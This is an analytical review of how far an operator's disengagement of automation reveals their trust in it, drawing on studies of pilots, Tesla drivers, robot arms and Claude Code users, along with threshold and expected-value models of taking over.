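In a hypothetical group of 100 pilots, 20 have low trust in the autopilot. Each of those 20 has a 50% chance of disengaging it on a given flight, and each of the other 80 has a 15% chance. On average, 10 pilots with low trust and 12 of the others will disengage it, so the probability that a pilot who disengages has low trust is 10 in 22, or about 45%. That is more than double the 20% for the whole group, but a pilot who disengages is still more likely not to have low trust.

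If the other pilots disengage with a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.15, only 4 of them will do so. The probability that a pilot who disengages has low trust is then 10 out of 14, or about 71%. Pilots with low trust behave exactly as before, so disengagement is better evidence of low trust only because fewer pilots disengage for other reasons.

The other pilots disengage more often in some conditions than in others, so observers should compare disengagements made in similar conditions. Their rate of 0.15 might be the average of 0.05 in calm air and 0.25 in turbulence, with half of all flights in each. If pilots with low trust disengage half the time in both, a pilot who disengages in calm air has a 71% chance of having low trust. In turbulence the chance is only 33%, because 20 of the other 80 pilots also disengage. An airline that used the 45% figure for every flight would underestimate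 the chance of low trust in calm air and overestimate it in turbulence.

Leaving the autopilot on is weak evidence of trust. In the original example, 10 of the 78 pilots who leave it on have low trust, so the probability of low trust falls only from 20% to 13%.

Repeated disengagements are stronger evidence of low trust if they have separate causes. In the original example, a pilot who disengages on two unrelated flights has about a 74% chance of having low trust. If the same gusty runway caused both disengagements, the second adds much less evidence. This is another reason to record the conditions of each disengagement.

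These figures assume a stronger link between low trust and disengagement than most experiments have found. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.15 correspond to a correlation of about 0.34, more than twice Patton's average. With a correlation near 0.15 and the same total of 22 disengagements, about 7 would come from pilots with low trust and 15 from the rest, so the chance of low trust after a disengagement would be 32%. If all we know about a pilot is that they once switched off the autopilot, the chance that they have low trust is probably nearer to 32% than to 71%.

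### Trust in one part of a system

Ratings and behaviour may differ partly because a pilot disengages a particular function or machine, whereas questionnaires often cover the automation as a whole. This difference matters most in a team with several autonomous parts.

The US Army's Wingman programme developed a robotic combat vehicle that soldiers control from another vehicle. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics*, studied 28 West Point cadets in a simulation of it and had complete data from 24. The cadets worked in pairs. One supervised the robot's driving and could switch between autonomous modes and remote control. The other supervised its weapon, which could find targets and stay aimed at them, but the cadet decided when to fire. A retired Army gunnery instructor working with the experimenters played the commander.

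The cadets gave separate ratings of their trust in the weapon autonomy, the driving autonomy and the team after a practice run and after each of two gunnery exercises. Trust in the weapon and trust in the driving correlated at 0.53 among the cadets who controlled the weapon and 0.44 among those who controlled the driving, so one accounted for only about 19% to 28% of the variation in the other. Both groups trusted the weapon less, rating it about 4.5 out of 7 on average and the driving above 5.

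If a cadet had taken over the driving by remote control, their trust in the driving would have been a better comparison than a single rating of trust in "the robot", which would partly have reflected their doubts about the weapon. Schaefer and colleagues logged how often the cadets intervened, but they didn't publish a comparison of these interventions with the trust ratings. The experiment therefore shows that people distinguish between the parts of a system, but not whether their interventions follow the distinction.

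Fighter pilots seem to distinguish between individual machines as well. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a cockpit simulator experiment by Joseph Lyons and others. Thirteen experienced pilots each supervised four drones at a time, reported any odd behaviour, and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

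Earlier laboratory research had found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable component lowers people's trust in the others. In this experiment, the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when another drone made errors. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small pull-down effect, and Lyons told Dolan that others should replicate the experiment.

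If a pilot rates one drone at 2 out of 7 and the other three at 6, the average is 5, which looks like fairly high trust in the group. If the pilot then takes the low-rated drone out of autonomous control, a researcher who compared this act with the average would record a mismatch, even though the act was consistent with the pilot's low trust in that drone. The opposite mistake is possible where the pull-down effect occurs, because a pilot might disengage a reliable drone after a different one failed. An engineer who inspected the disengaged drone would then find nothing wrong with it.

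The same problem may have contributed to the gap that Ranes and colleagues found. Their aviators completed one trust questionnaire per trial but had separate automation for each of four jobs. They switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources but only 25 of 68 for communications. An aviator who trusted the automation with one of these jobs but not the other could not express this in a single score. The aviators may also have found communications easy enough to do by hand.

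### Asking operators or watching them

The trust ratings used so far as the standard for judging disengagement have weaknesses of their own, including their timing. An experimenter has to interrupt the task to ask about trust or wait until it is over. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that disagreed about whether an early or a late failure reduces trust more. One used a questionnaire after the task, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds, and found that late failures were worse. The other added up changes in trust during the task and found that early failures were worse, possibly because the task ended before the experimenters could record the full effect of a late one. Ebinger and colleagues asked their own drivers repeatedly on a further drive and found that trust fell by about 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was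 not significant.

People's answers may also reflect how well the task went. In the second Wingman exercise, crews that hit their targets faster reported more trust in the weapon autonomy, with a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust across 12 crews. Schaefer and colleagues conclude that crews trust the weapon when they can use it effectively. However, the cadets gave their ratings after the exercise, so a good result might have improved their mood and raised their ratings. Schaefer and colleagues also warn that self-reports are prone to reporting bias and vary with the task and the crew.

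Researchers often alter established trust questionnaires to suit their own experiments, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that this can easily undo their validation. Existing surveys were designed to measure trust either in people or in automation, and *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) notes that they may miss what is distinctive about teams that contain both. A single spoken question, like the one Ebinger and colleagues used, is quick enough to repeat during a drive, but it is less precise than a questionnaire and doesn't reveal why the driver gave that answer.

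Counting disengagements avoids several of these problems. A continuous log doesn't interrupt the operator or depend on their memory. Disengagements are also harder to fake than ratings, because a pilot who switches off the autopilot has to fly the aircraft. Ranes and colleagues cite an earlier review, also led by Ranes, that judged behavioural measures the most suitable way to assess trust in aeromedical work. The review highly recommended five of them, including intervention, which covers taking manual control even when the automation is accurate.

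Operators are less likely to disengage a system carelessly or idly because doing so has consequences for them, but outside pressure can still affect their choice. If an airline asks its pilots to justify every disengagement, a pilot who distrusts the autopilot has a reason to leave it on. Even an accurate log of behaviour may not measure trust accurately. Ranes and colleagues take their results to show that questionnaires alone can't predict how aviators will use automation. The same results could equally show that use of automation doesn't reveal how much aviators trust it, and the comparison alone can't establish which measure is at fault.

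Patton found that people who reported more trust looked at the automation less, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The average correlation was −0.31, about twice as strong as the average for dependence, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variation and comes from two experiments with 41 people in total.

Schaefer and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure. For disengagement, a simple version would be to ask operators, straight after they take over, how much they trusted the function they just switched off. The question would then be about the same event as the disengagement, and operators would have little time to forget. They could also easily use their answer to justify switching the function off, so researchers would need to ask the same question at moments when operators had left the system on.

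## Other reasons operators disengage a system

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 drivers who used Tesla's driving automation. Some switched it off because they expected it to fail, but others wanted to enjoy driving a mountain road themselves or had a passenger who hated the automation.

The drivers used two systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on motorways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, then a test version, did the same on other roads. Both required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. The interviews took place by video call between February and June 2022. Drivers explained whether and why they disengaged each system, and when it disengaged itself. Nordhoff and De Winter grouped the answers and kept the reasons that at least five drivers had mentioned. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker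 (2024) also analysed the interviews in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*.

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their drivers through Tesla forums and social media, and describe them as early adopters who do not represent ordinary users. The drivers were 91% men and 30% engineers. People who give up on a system tend to stop reading forums about it, so the sample probably contains too few drivers who gave up on the automation and too many who enjoy trying out new software.

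Nordhoff and De Winter used the answers to build a model with three parties: the driver, the automation and other people. The driver judges whether the automation can handle the situation. The automation monitors the driver's hands and speed, and may shut itself down. The driver also guesses how passengers and other road users feel about how the car is moving. The rule that compares trust with self-confidence leaves out these other people, but a driver who trusts the car may switch it off because a passenger doesn't trust it.

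### Which reasons express distrust

Distrust was clearest when drivers took over before a manoeuvre because they doubted that the car could do it safely. One driver sometimes refused to let FSD Beta turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, because the only way to learn whether it would accelerate properly was to risk a crash. Erratic steering also gave drivers reason to distrust the car. Another driver described a swerve strong enough to pull their arm off the armrest, and found nothing in the dashcam video to explain it.

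Drivers who switched off the automation for pleasure had no such complaint. One took over when first in the queue at a traffic light, because Autopilot never used the car's full acceleration, and switched Autopilot back on at normal speed. Another drove manually to get a sandwich because the trip was too short to bother with FSD Beta. Drivers in a hurry took over because the car drove too cautiously, and Ribbit's test pilots also taxied manually out of impatience.

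Embarrassment is harder to classify. One driver saw a woman at a corner with her dog and thought FSD Beta probably wouldn't hit them, but switched it off in case it made a clumsy turn in front of her. This driver trusted the car to turn safely but not smoothly. Passengers' discomfort can also be hard to separate from the driver's own. One driver's wife had threatened divorce if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again, but he had also had three near-accidents with it, which might have been reason enough to switch it off.

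New software releases led some drivers to test the car's limits. One driver tried each release on the same stretches of road and, if the car did something bad several times, stopped using FSD Beta until the next release. A disengagement that began as a test could therefore end in distrust. Another driver saw little point in using FSD Beta between releases because they already knew what it would do.

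Some disengagements were accidental. The car checked that drivers were attentive by sensing their hands on the wheel, and drivers who pushed the wheel a little too hard to pass this check switched the automation off. A log might record this as a takeover by the driver, even though it was unintentional.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a later analysis of the same interviews, counts how often drivers mentioned each reason. Anticipated failure had 138 mentions and erratic steering 18. Among the reasons that need not express distrust, software releases had 35, passengers' discomfort 28, enjoyment of driving 17, constraints such as a short trip 14, and embarrassment 2. These are counts of words rather than disengagements, so distrust may be less dominant than it seems. A computer searched for a term for each reason within ten words of a term for disengaging, so a talkative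 driver could add several mentions. The search also missed some mentions, since it found only 2 of embarrassment even though at least five drivers had to bring up a reason for it to qualify as a category.

Many other mentions were of a place or a condition, such as bad weather (75) or heavy traffic (80), which don't show the driver's attitude. A driver who takes over in snow may have lost confidence in the car, or may know that snow covers its cameras.

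The drivers' trust ratings support the view that people also disengage systems they trust. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker report that 93% of the drivers trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it, whereas 42% trusted FSD Beta and 36% did not. Drivers still disengaged Autopilot. One switched it off at a particular motorway corner where the map data was wrong, drove round the corner by hand and switched it back on. A driver can rate Autopilot highly overall and still distrust it at one corner.

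Tesla's system has improved since 2022. One driver in the interviews doubted that FSD Beta could run for ten minutes without a disengagement, and another had managed about a kilometre without one. By August 2026, some owners were using its successor for nearly all their driving, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). They remained responsible for the car at all times, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print still required drivers to watch the road.

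Drivers still have good reasons to take over. In 2022, one had to brake when FSD Beta accelerated towards a moving train at a rural crossing. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) reported a driver's account of a car with the latest software that failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly hit a train. But if such failures become rarer while people keep taking joyrides, a growing share of disengagements will be unrelated to distrust.

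### Workload, risk and rules

Supervising a system can be more tiring than doing the task manually. Several Tesla drivers switched off FSD Beta when they were tired. One said they would have to pay attention anyway, and preferred not to also wonder whether the car would slow down in the middle of an intersection. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, found that FSD Beta required constant supervision, while drivers became complacent with Autopilot and some slept. A tired driver might therefore switch off FSD Beta but leave Autopilot on, which would be the more dangerous choice if they then stopped watching the road.

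A high workload can lead operators to keep automation on or to switch it off, depending on where the work comes from. Kohn and colleagues observe that busy people leave automation on because they have no attention to spare. A pilot busy with the radio has a reason to keep the autopilot on, whereas a driver busy watching the automation can reduce their workload by switching it off.

Disengaging a system to avoid the work of supervising it may partly be a sign of distrust, because a driver who trusted FSD Beta completely would find it less stressful to watch. But Tesla told drivers to keep watching however well the car drove, so a conscientious driver could find supervision tiring even with a flawless system. An interviewer could distinguish distrust from tiredness by asking whether the driver would have left the system on if they had been allowed to look away.

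Perceived risk can also lead people to take over from a system they expect to work. One Tesla driver braked by hand about 80% of the time when cars ahead slowed quickly, despite being "pretty sure it would stop". The car braked later than the driver would have, and by the time the driver knew whether it would stop, it might have been too late to intervene.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker would describe this driver as trusting the car but feeling unsafe. They treat trust as a belief about what the automation can do and perceived safety as a feeling, and propose that the belief comes first and influences the feeling. The distinction fits the braking driver well, but the proposed order is only a hypothesis, because drivers described both in the same interview and someone who feels afraid may then conclude that the car is unreliable.

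Drivers also switch a system off, or use it less, because of rules that limit how it drives or how they can use it. Autopilot would not exceed a set speed by itself, and if a driver used the accelerator to go faster, it could shut itself off and stay off until they parked. One driver avoided this by switching it off, speeding past other cars and switching it back on. After the US road safety regulator stopped FSD Beta from rolling slowly through stop signs, one driver used it less because the full stops held up traffic.

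### Taking over to get a better result

Drivers may also take over because they expect a better outcome, even from a system that is usually right. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled how drivers respond when an automated car suggests what to do. The expected value of a decision is

V = p × G₁ + (1 − p) × G₂

where p is the probability that the car's suggestion is right, G₁ is what the driver gains from the decision if it is right, and G₂ is what they gain if it is wrong. Losses count as negative gains.

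To estimate the gains, Zhang and colleagues asked 315 people to rate combinations of suggestion and decision from −10 to 10. One scenario was a junction where another vehicle might be coming. On average, people rated driving on at 2.77 if there was nothing to avoid and −3.96 if there was. They rated avoiding at 0.25 if it was unnecessary and 5.57 if it prevented a collision.

Suppose the car suggests driving on and is right 90% of the time. Driving on is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96, or about 2.1, and avoiding is worth about 0.8, so the driver should accept the suggestion. If the car is right only 75% of the time, driving on is worth about 1.1 and avoiding about 1.6, so the driver should override the car even though they expect it to be right three times out of four. Overriding becomes the better choice when accuracy falls below about 79%.

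For a choice between two routes, by contrast, the ratings favour following a car that is right 75% of the time. A driver whose opinion of the car stayed the same would therefore override it at the junction but accept its route. An observer who saw only the junction might conclude that the driver distrusted the car in general.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how closely people's decisions matched the best ones available. In a simulator, 54 participants heard how accurate the car was, listened to its suggestion and pressed a key to choose. With as much time as they wanted, they fell short of the best expected gain by 15.4% on average. Another 54 participants, who had to decide quickly, fell short by 24.4% with 2.5 seconds and by 48.8% with half a second. Under time pressure, people followed the car's suggestions more in the collision task and chose the cautious option more when overtaking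 or selecting a route. People who take over in a hurry may therefore be acting out of habitual caution, with little thought about whether the car was right.

The experiments don't closely match the situation of a driver who switches off a car unprompted. Participants responded to a suggestion, learned the car's accuracy from the experimenters, and never saw the consequences of their choices. A real driver would have to notice the problem and estimate the accuracy. That estimate is close to what most people mean by trust in the car, so the model doesn't replace trust as an explanation. Like Mayer and colleagues' model, the model separates the driver's opinion of the car from the stakes.

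### Experienced programmers who interrupt more

If people stop a system because they distrust it, those who trust it more should stop it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software for a programmer, and found a pattern that seems to contradict this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, at the time, the agent by default asked for approval before it wrote to a file or ran a system command. Users could instead let it proceed without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval.

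Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, which Anthropic interprets as a gradual build-up of trust. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Taken alone, the rise in interruptions might suggest that programmers trusted the agent less as they got to know it.

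Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong.

For example, a programmer might want to correct the agent in 10 of every 100 turns. While approving each step, they make eight corrections by refusing a request and two by interrupting. After switching to auto-approval, they get no requests, so they make all ten by interrupting. Interruptions increase fivefold, although the programmer objects to the agent's work as often as before. If the agent improved and the programmer objected only seven times, interruptions would still more than triple.

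The published figures are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed new users towards approving each step. The figures also compare accounts with different levels of experience, and people who dislike an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from dissatisfied users leaving. A stronger test would follow the same users and check whether their interruptions increased when they switched to auto-approval.

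Data on Anthropic's own staff better fit the ordinary reading, that people intervene less as they come to trust a system. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions can therefore fall as a system improves, even though they rise with experience in the wider population. Both results are compatible with growing trust in the agent, so whether interruptions rise or fall is a poor guide to trust unless we also know how people supervise.

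Approving a step is not good evidence of trust either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Many people were evidently approving requests without reading them, so a new user who rarely refuses or interrupts may not be paying attention.

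Letting the agent run has also since become a weaker sign of trust. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. A user who leaves auto mode on may trust the agent, trust the check, or never have opened the settings. Switching it off is also ambiguous, because the check always blocks certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this has to switch off auto mode or run the command by hand, however much they trust the agent.

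### Whether an interruption is a disengagement

An operator who disengages a system takes over its work, but a user who interrupts Claude Code may just correct the agent and let it continue. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, and in another 7%, they had enough help to continue alone.

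Only the last two reasons clearly describe people taking over the work, and together they make up 14% of interruptions. If that share applied to experienced users, who interrupt about 9% of turns, they would take over in roughly 1.3% of turns. For beginners the figure would be 0.7%. But Anthropic's breakdown combines users of all levels, so it can't show whether these takeovers increase with experience. Taking over also doesn't prove dissatisfaction, since a programmer who has received enough help may be pleased with the agent.

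When FSD Beta hesitated at an empty intersection, some Tesla drivers tapped the accelerator to hurry it along but left it in control. Most interruptions of Claude Code are closer to this than to disengagement, because the user is directing the system, for example by supplying a missing fact. A user who abandons auto-approval halfway through a session, or who writes the rest of the program by hand, would be closer to disengaging.

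The Claude Code data are therefore a weaker counterexample than they first appear. They show that people can intervene more often as they give a system more freedom, but not that they switch it off more often. An observer also has to exclude stops that the system initiates. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In auto mode, it also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row.

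### Justified and unjustified disengagements

Whether a disengagement was justified is a separate question from whether the operator's trust was falling. In the table, a disengagement is justified if the system would have failed at the task or done it worse than the operator. "Not justified" means only that the system would have succeeded and done at least as well as the operator. It isn't a criticism of someone who takes over for fun.

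| | Trust is falling | Trust is not falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | FSD Beta swerves towards a car in the next lane. The driver takes over and now expects it to swerve again. | The driver switches off Autopilot at a corner where they know its map is wrong, as on every trip. |
| **Not justified** | FSD Beta starts a turn that it would have completed safely. The driver takes over in alarm and thinks worse of it. | The driver switches off Autopilot to enjoy a mountain road. |

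Low but steady trust belongs in the right-hand column. For example, the driver at the badly mapped corner doesn't trust Autopilot there, but has learned nothing new about it.

Whether and how soon the operator re-engages the system helps to separate the columns. The driver who switched off Autopilot at the corner turned it back on after the turn. Another driver, whose car braked without cause from about 80 miles an hour to 40, didn't use the automation for the next month. The long gap suggests that the driver's trust had fallen, because it lasted well after the danger had passed. A short gap is fairly good evidence that trust hadn't fallen far. But a driver whom the car has locked out until they park can't re-engage the system, and one who has switched it off for a rainstorm has a reason to wait until the rain stops.

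Where a driver disengages the system also matters. A driver who does so at only one corner probably objects to how the car handles that corner. If the same driver starts disengaging on roads where they used to leave the system on, a general loss of trust is more likely. Comparing drivers can help show whether a disengagement was justified. If many drivers take over at the same corner, the system may well have a fault there, but if only one does, the explanation more likely lies with that driver. This comparison can still mislead, because a turn that looks frightening but is safe could alarm everyone.

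Operators can explain motives that a log can't record, such as a passenger's complaint or a wish to drive. An interviewer could ask what they expected the system to do next, and whether they would have left it on if they had been alone. Their answers are less useful for judging whether they needed to take over. One Tesla driver who took over for fear of a head-on collision thought the car would have corrected itself, but was unwilling to wait to find out.

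## How the trust an operator needs changes from moment to moment

In the threshold account of disengagement, an operator takes over when their required trust, the trust they need in order to leave the system in control, exceeds their actual trust. Both vary over time. A driver who takes over from a car that would probably have corrected itself may trust it as much as they did a minute earlier, but now need more trust to leave it in control.

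If operators weigh their trust only against their self-confidence, the trust they need to leave the system on equals their self-confidence minus their reluctance to switch. In the threshold account, perceived risk, workload and even impatience can also change how much trust they need.

Suppose three pilots each start a flight with trust in the autopilot of 0.70 and required trust of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first sees the autopilot drift off its heading several times and loses trust. The second meets a gusty crosswind close to the ground and needs more trust than before. The third experiences a milder version of both.

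| | Trust | Required trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the flight | 0.70 | 0.50 | Autopilot stays on |
| Wandering autopilot | 0.45 | 0.50 | Pilot takes over |
| Gusty crosswind | 0.70 | 0.75 | Pilot takes over |
| Some of both | 0.60 | 0.65 | Pilot takes over |

All three pilots end up 0.05 short of the trust they need, and the log records the same event for each. The pilot in the crosswind has lost no trust, so that disengagement is not a sign of falling trust. In the mixed case, the takeover required both changes, so it can't be attributed to the autopilot or the wind alone.

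The distinction works only if required trust leaves out the operator's opinion of the system. A trust model from the early 1990s, which the textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* explains, doesn't meet this condition. Its "cooperation threshold" is

required trust = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

With a risk of 0.4, a competence of 0.8 and an importance of 0.9, required trust is 0.45. Doubling the risk raises it to 0.9, and so does halving the perceived competence. If an autopilot flew badly, the pilot's required trust would therefore rise, so a rise would no longer show that the pilot's opinion of the autopilot had not fallen. Mayer and colleagues avoided this problem by defining perceived risk separately from the person's opinion of the other party.

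### The test flights, phase by phase

Wang and colleagues applied the threshold account to Ribbit's test flights. The flights produced about 200 hours of data in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the aircraft's demonstrated maximum. The published curves show the crews' estimates of trust and required trust during sample stretches of normal flight.

The crews needed very little trust while the aircraft taxied, because it moved and responded slowly and followed fixed taxiways. The pilots who took over out of impatience did so on flights meant to test something other than taxiing. The gentle braking annoyed these pilots, but the engineers thought the system was performing as it should.

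Required trust rose steadily during the takeoff roll. Acceleration and vibration increased, and the pilot had to monitor the engine, the centreline and the remaining runway while listening to the radio. Just after lift-off, the autopilot switched from its control rules for the ground roll to those for a full-power climb. Required trust fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure.

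Even a safe dip of the nose just after lift-off lowers trust, and it does so when the pilot needs the most trust to leave the system on. If a dip lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.65, the pilot takes over when required trust is 0.70 but not when it is 0.50. Disengagements could therefore cluster around takeoff even if a dip lowered trust by the same amount in every phase of flight.

A pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch is one of several early signs that may precede a disengagement. Wang and colleagues interpreted it as reflecting high required trust, but a pilot whose trust had fallen would hold their hand in the same place.

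During cruise, usually the longest phase, the autopilot flew more smoothly than the test pilot and held its path more precisely, and the crews' trust slowly rose. Wang and colleagues think that experience with ordinary autopilots gave the crews some trust before they flew with this one. That experience may also have raised their expectations, and with them the trust they required.

Trust did not rise on flights that measured the aircraft's stability, in which the pilot or the autopilot rocked the aircraft back and forth at different frequencies. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the autopilot was, although they knew the autopilot had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stress of the motion and the pilots' sense of control lowered their trust. It seems at least as likely that the pilots' opinion of the autopilot was unchanged and they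 needed more trust to sit through a violent manoeuvre they weren't controlling.

Required trust rose fastest and highest during landing. The aircraft had to lose energy, which is generally harder to manage than gaining it, and cutting engine power just before touchdown took away one means of control. After the aircraft left the runway, trust and required trust returned towards their taxi levels.

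If these curves are right, a disengagement during landing is the weakest evidence of low trust, because even a fairly trusting pilot might take over then. A disengagement during taxi should be the strongest evidence, because taxi requires so little trust. However, pilots also took over during taxi because they were bored with the autopilot's driving, so a disengagement then may not reflect low trust.

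Gao and Lee expect that when a decision is risky, people need a larger difference between trust and self-confidence before they switch. That would make a pilot slower to take over during landing, which conflicts with the high trust requirement in that phase. Time pressure may explain the conflict, because in the decision theory that Gao and Lee extended, people with less time to decide settle for a smaller difference.

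### How much the trust curves can prove

The crews drew the curves afterwards, partly from the disengagements themselves, so the curves aren't independent evidence that a disengagement marks a shortfall of trust. Their other clues included precautionary body language and how far the aircraft strayed from its intended path. The hovering hand therefore isn't independent evidence for the shape of the curves, because it was one of the clues the crews relied on when drawing them.

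The clues also give little indication of which curve moved. A rater who watches a takeover in gusty wind has to decide whether to lower the trust curve or raise the other one, and probably relies on common sense about wind to do so. A better test would be to show raters the same videos with the disengagements cut out, or to have pilots rate their trust before each phase.

Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, which was developing the aircraft, and the company kept some technical details confidential. Wang and colleagues give no figures for their statement that the autopilot always outperformed the test pilot on comfort and precision. They do acknowledge that the flights weren't designed for trust research, and they conclude that their approach can't yet produce detailed numerical predictions. The study is most useful as a description of when experienced crews felt they needed more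 trust, and why.

### The IMPACTS homeostasis model

Wang and colleagues took the idea of comparing trust with a threshold from a model called IMPACTS homeostasis. IMPACTS stands for seven properties that a trustworthy system should have: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Intention, for example, means that the system acts in line with what its human partner wants. The model aims to keep trust at the level the system deserves, much as homeostasis keeps a body's temperature steady.

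In *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (2024), Ming Hou of Canada's defence research agency, who co-wrote the flight study, describes software for doing this. The software estimates the operator's trust from their general disposition, the current situation, and any difference between what the machine did and what the operator expected. It also estimates how much trust the machine deserves, partly from the machine's self-assessment. If the operator's trust is above or below the deserved level by more than a set limit, the software chooses a way to repair it. A robot that arrived late after losing its GPS signal might apologise, explain the delay and suggest that the operator steer until the signal returns.

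The limits in Hou's design trigger a trust repair, whereas the threshold in the flight study triggers a takeover. Deserved trust and required trust can also differ widely. Suppose a pilot's trust is 0.60, the autopilot deserves 0.85 and the situation requires 0.50. The pilot leaves the autopilot on, but the software should try to raise trust. If trust and deserved trust are both 0.85 and a difficult landing requires 0.90, the pilot takes over even though trust needs no repair. Software that treated this takeover as a sign of lost trust might persuade the pilot to trust the autopilot more than it deserves.

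The robot's suggestion that the operator steer creates another ambiguity. An operator who follows it switches off the automation because they believe the robot's report on its own condition, which is closer to trust than to distrust.

Hou reports that a large military exercise validated the seven properties as requirements for human-machine teams that manage weapons, but the exercise doesn't show that the thresholds work. In 2024 the trust management software was still a design, and Hou planned to test a prototype in simulations and field trials.

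### Trust ratings from during the task

Experiments that ask about trust while people work avoid the main weakness of the flight study. In one such experiment, reported in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table with a robot arm. The robot reached for three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, one at a time. Each time, the person either let it continue or picked up the object themselves, then rated their trust in the robot.

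The participants knew the score for each outcome. A success by the robot earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. Dropping a bottle lost no points, but dropping the can lost 4 and breaking the glass lost 9. Stepping in scored zero. Letting the robot continue is the better choice if the person puts its chance of success above 0 for a bottle, 0.67 for the can and 0.75 for the glass, by the same kind of expected-value calculation that Zhang and colleagues applied to drivers. Someone who puts it at 0.7 for every object should let the robot take the can and then stop it at the glass, even though they have lost no trust in it.

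People behaved roughly like this, letting the robot take the bottles even when they trusted it little, but stopping it at the glass unless their trust was higher. One version of the robot built trust by starting with the bottles and leaving the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people stopped this version at the glass 31% less often than a version that began with the glass. In a laboratory experiment with 20 participants, they stopped it 71% less often. The robot never dropped anything in either experiment, so every intervention was unnecessary.

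Knowing how much people trusted the robot added little to predictions of what they would do. Chen and colleagues fitted two models to data from 222 other participants. Both models took account of the object the robot was reaching for, but only one included trust. The model with trust fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4 (closer to zero is better), but it also had more adjustable parameters, which tends to improve the fit anyway. The object seems to have mattered at least as much as the person's trust in the robot.

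In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) studied 16 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself without error, but the drivers weren't told that it would, and they could freely switch the automation on and off. Construction zones made some stretches harder. The simulation paused at intersections, where drivers rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload from 0 to 100.

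For each driver, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a model in which trust changes every second:

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

Here k counts the seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The value of a sets how much of the previous second's trust carries over, b is the effect of the zone, and c is a steady drift. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The modelled driver takes over only when trust is low, perceived risk is high and workload is low, each relative to that driver's own threshold. (The flight study assumed the opposite about workload, which raised required trust during takeoff.)

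For six drivers, only trust crossed its threshold during the drive, and for three, only perceived risk did. Switching depended on both trust and perceived risk for two drivers, and on trust and workload for one. In the other four cases, none of the three measures crossed a threshold. Perceived risk tended to change fastest and trust slowest. If that holds elsewhere, a sudden takeover is more likely to reflect a sudden sense of danger than a sudden loss of trust.

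However, the evidence for takeovers driven by risk alone is fairly weak. Jeevanandam and Jain refitted seven of the models to half of each drive and tested them on the other half. The models correctly predicted 82% to 100% of the seconds for the three drivers in this test whose switching had depended only on trust, but 67% and 36% for the two who had responded only to risk. Jeevanandam and Jain left out the third risk-only driver, whose model had fitted too poorly.

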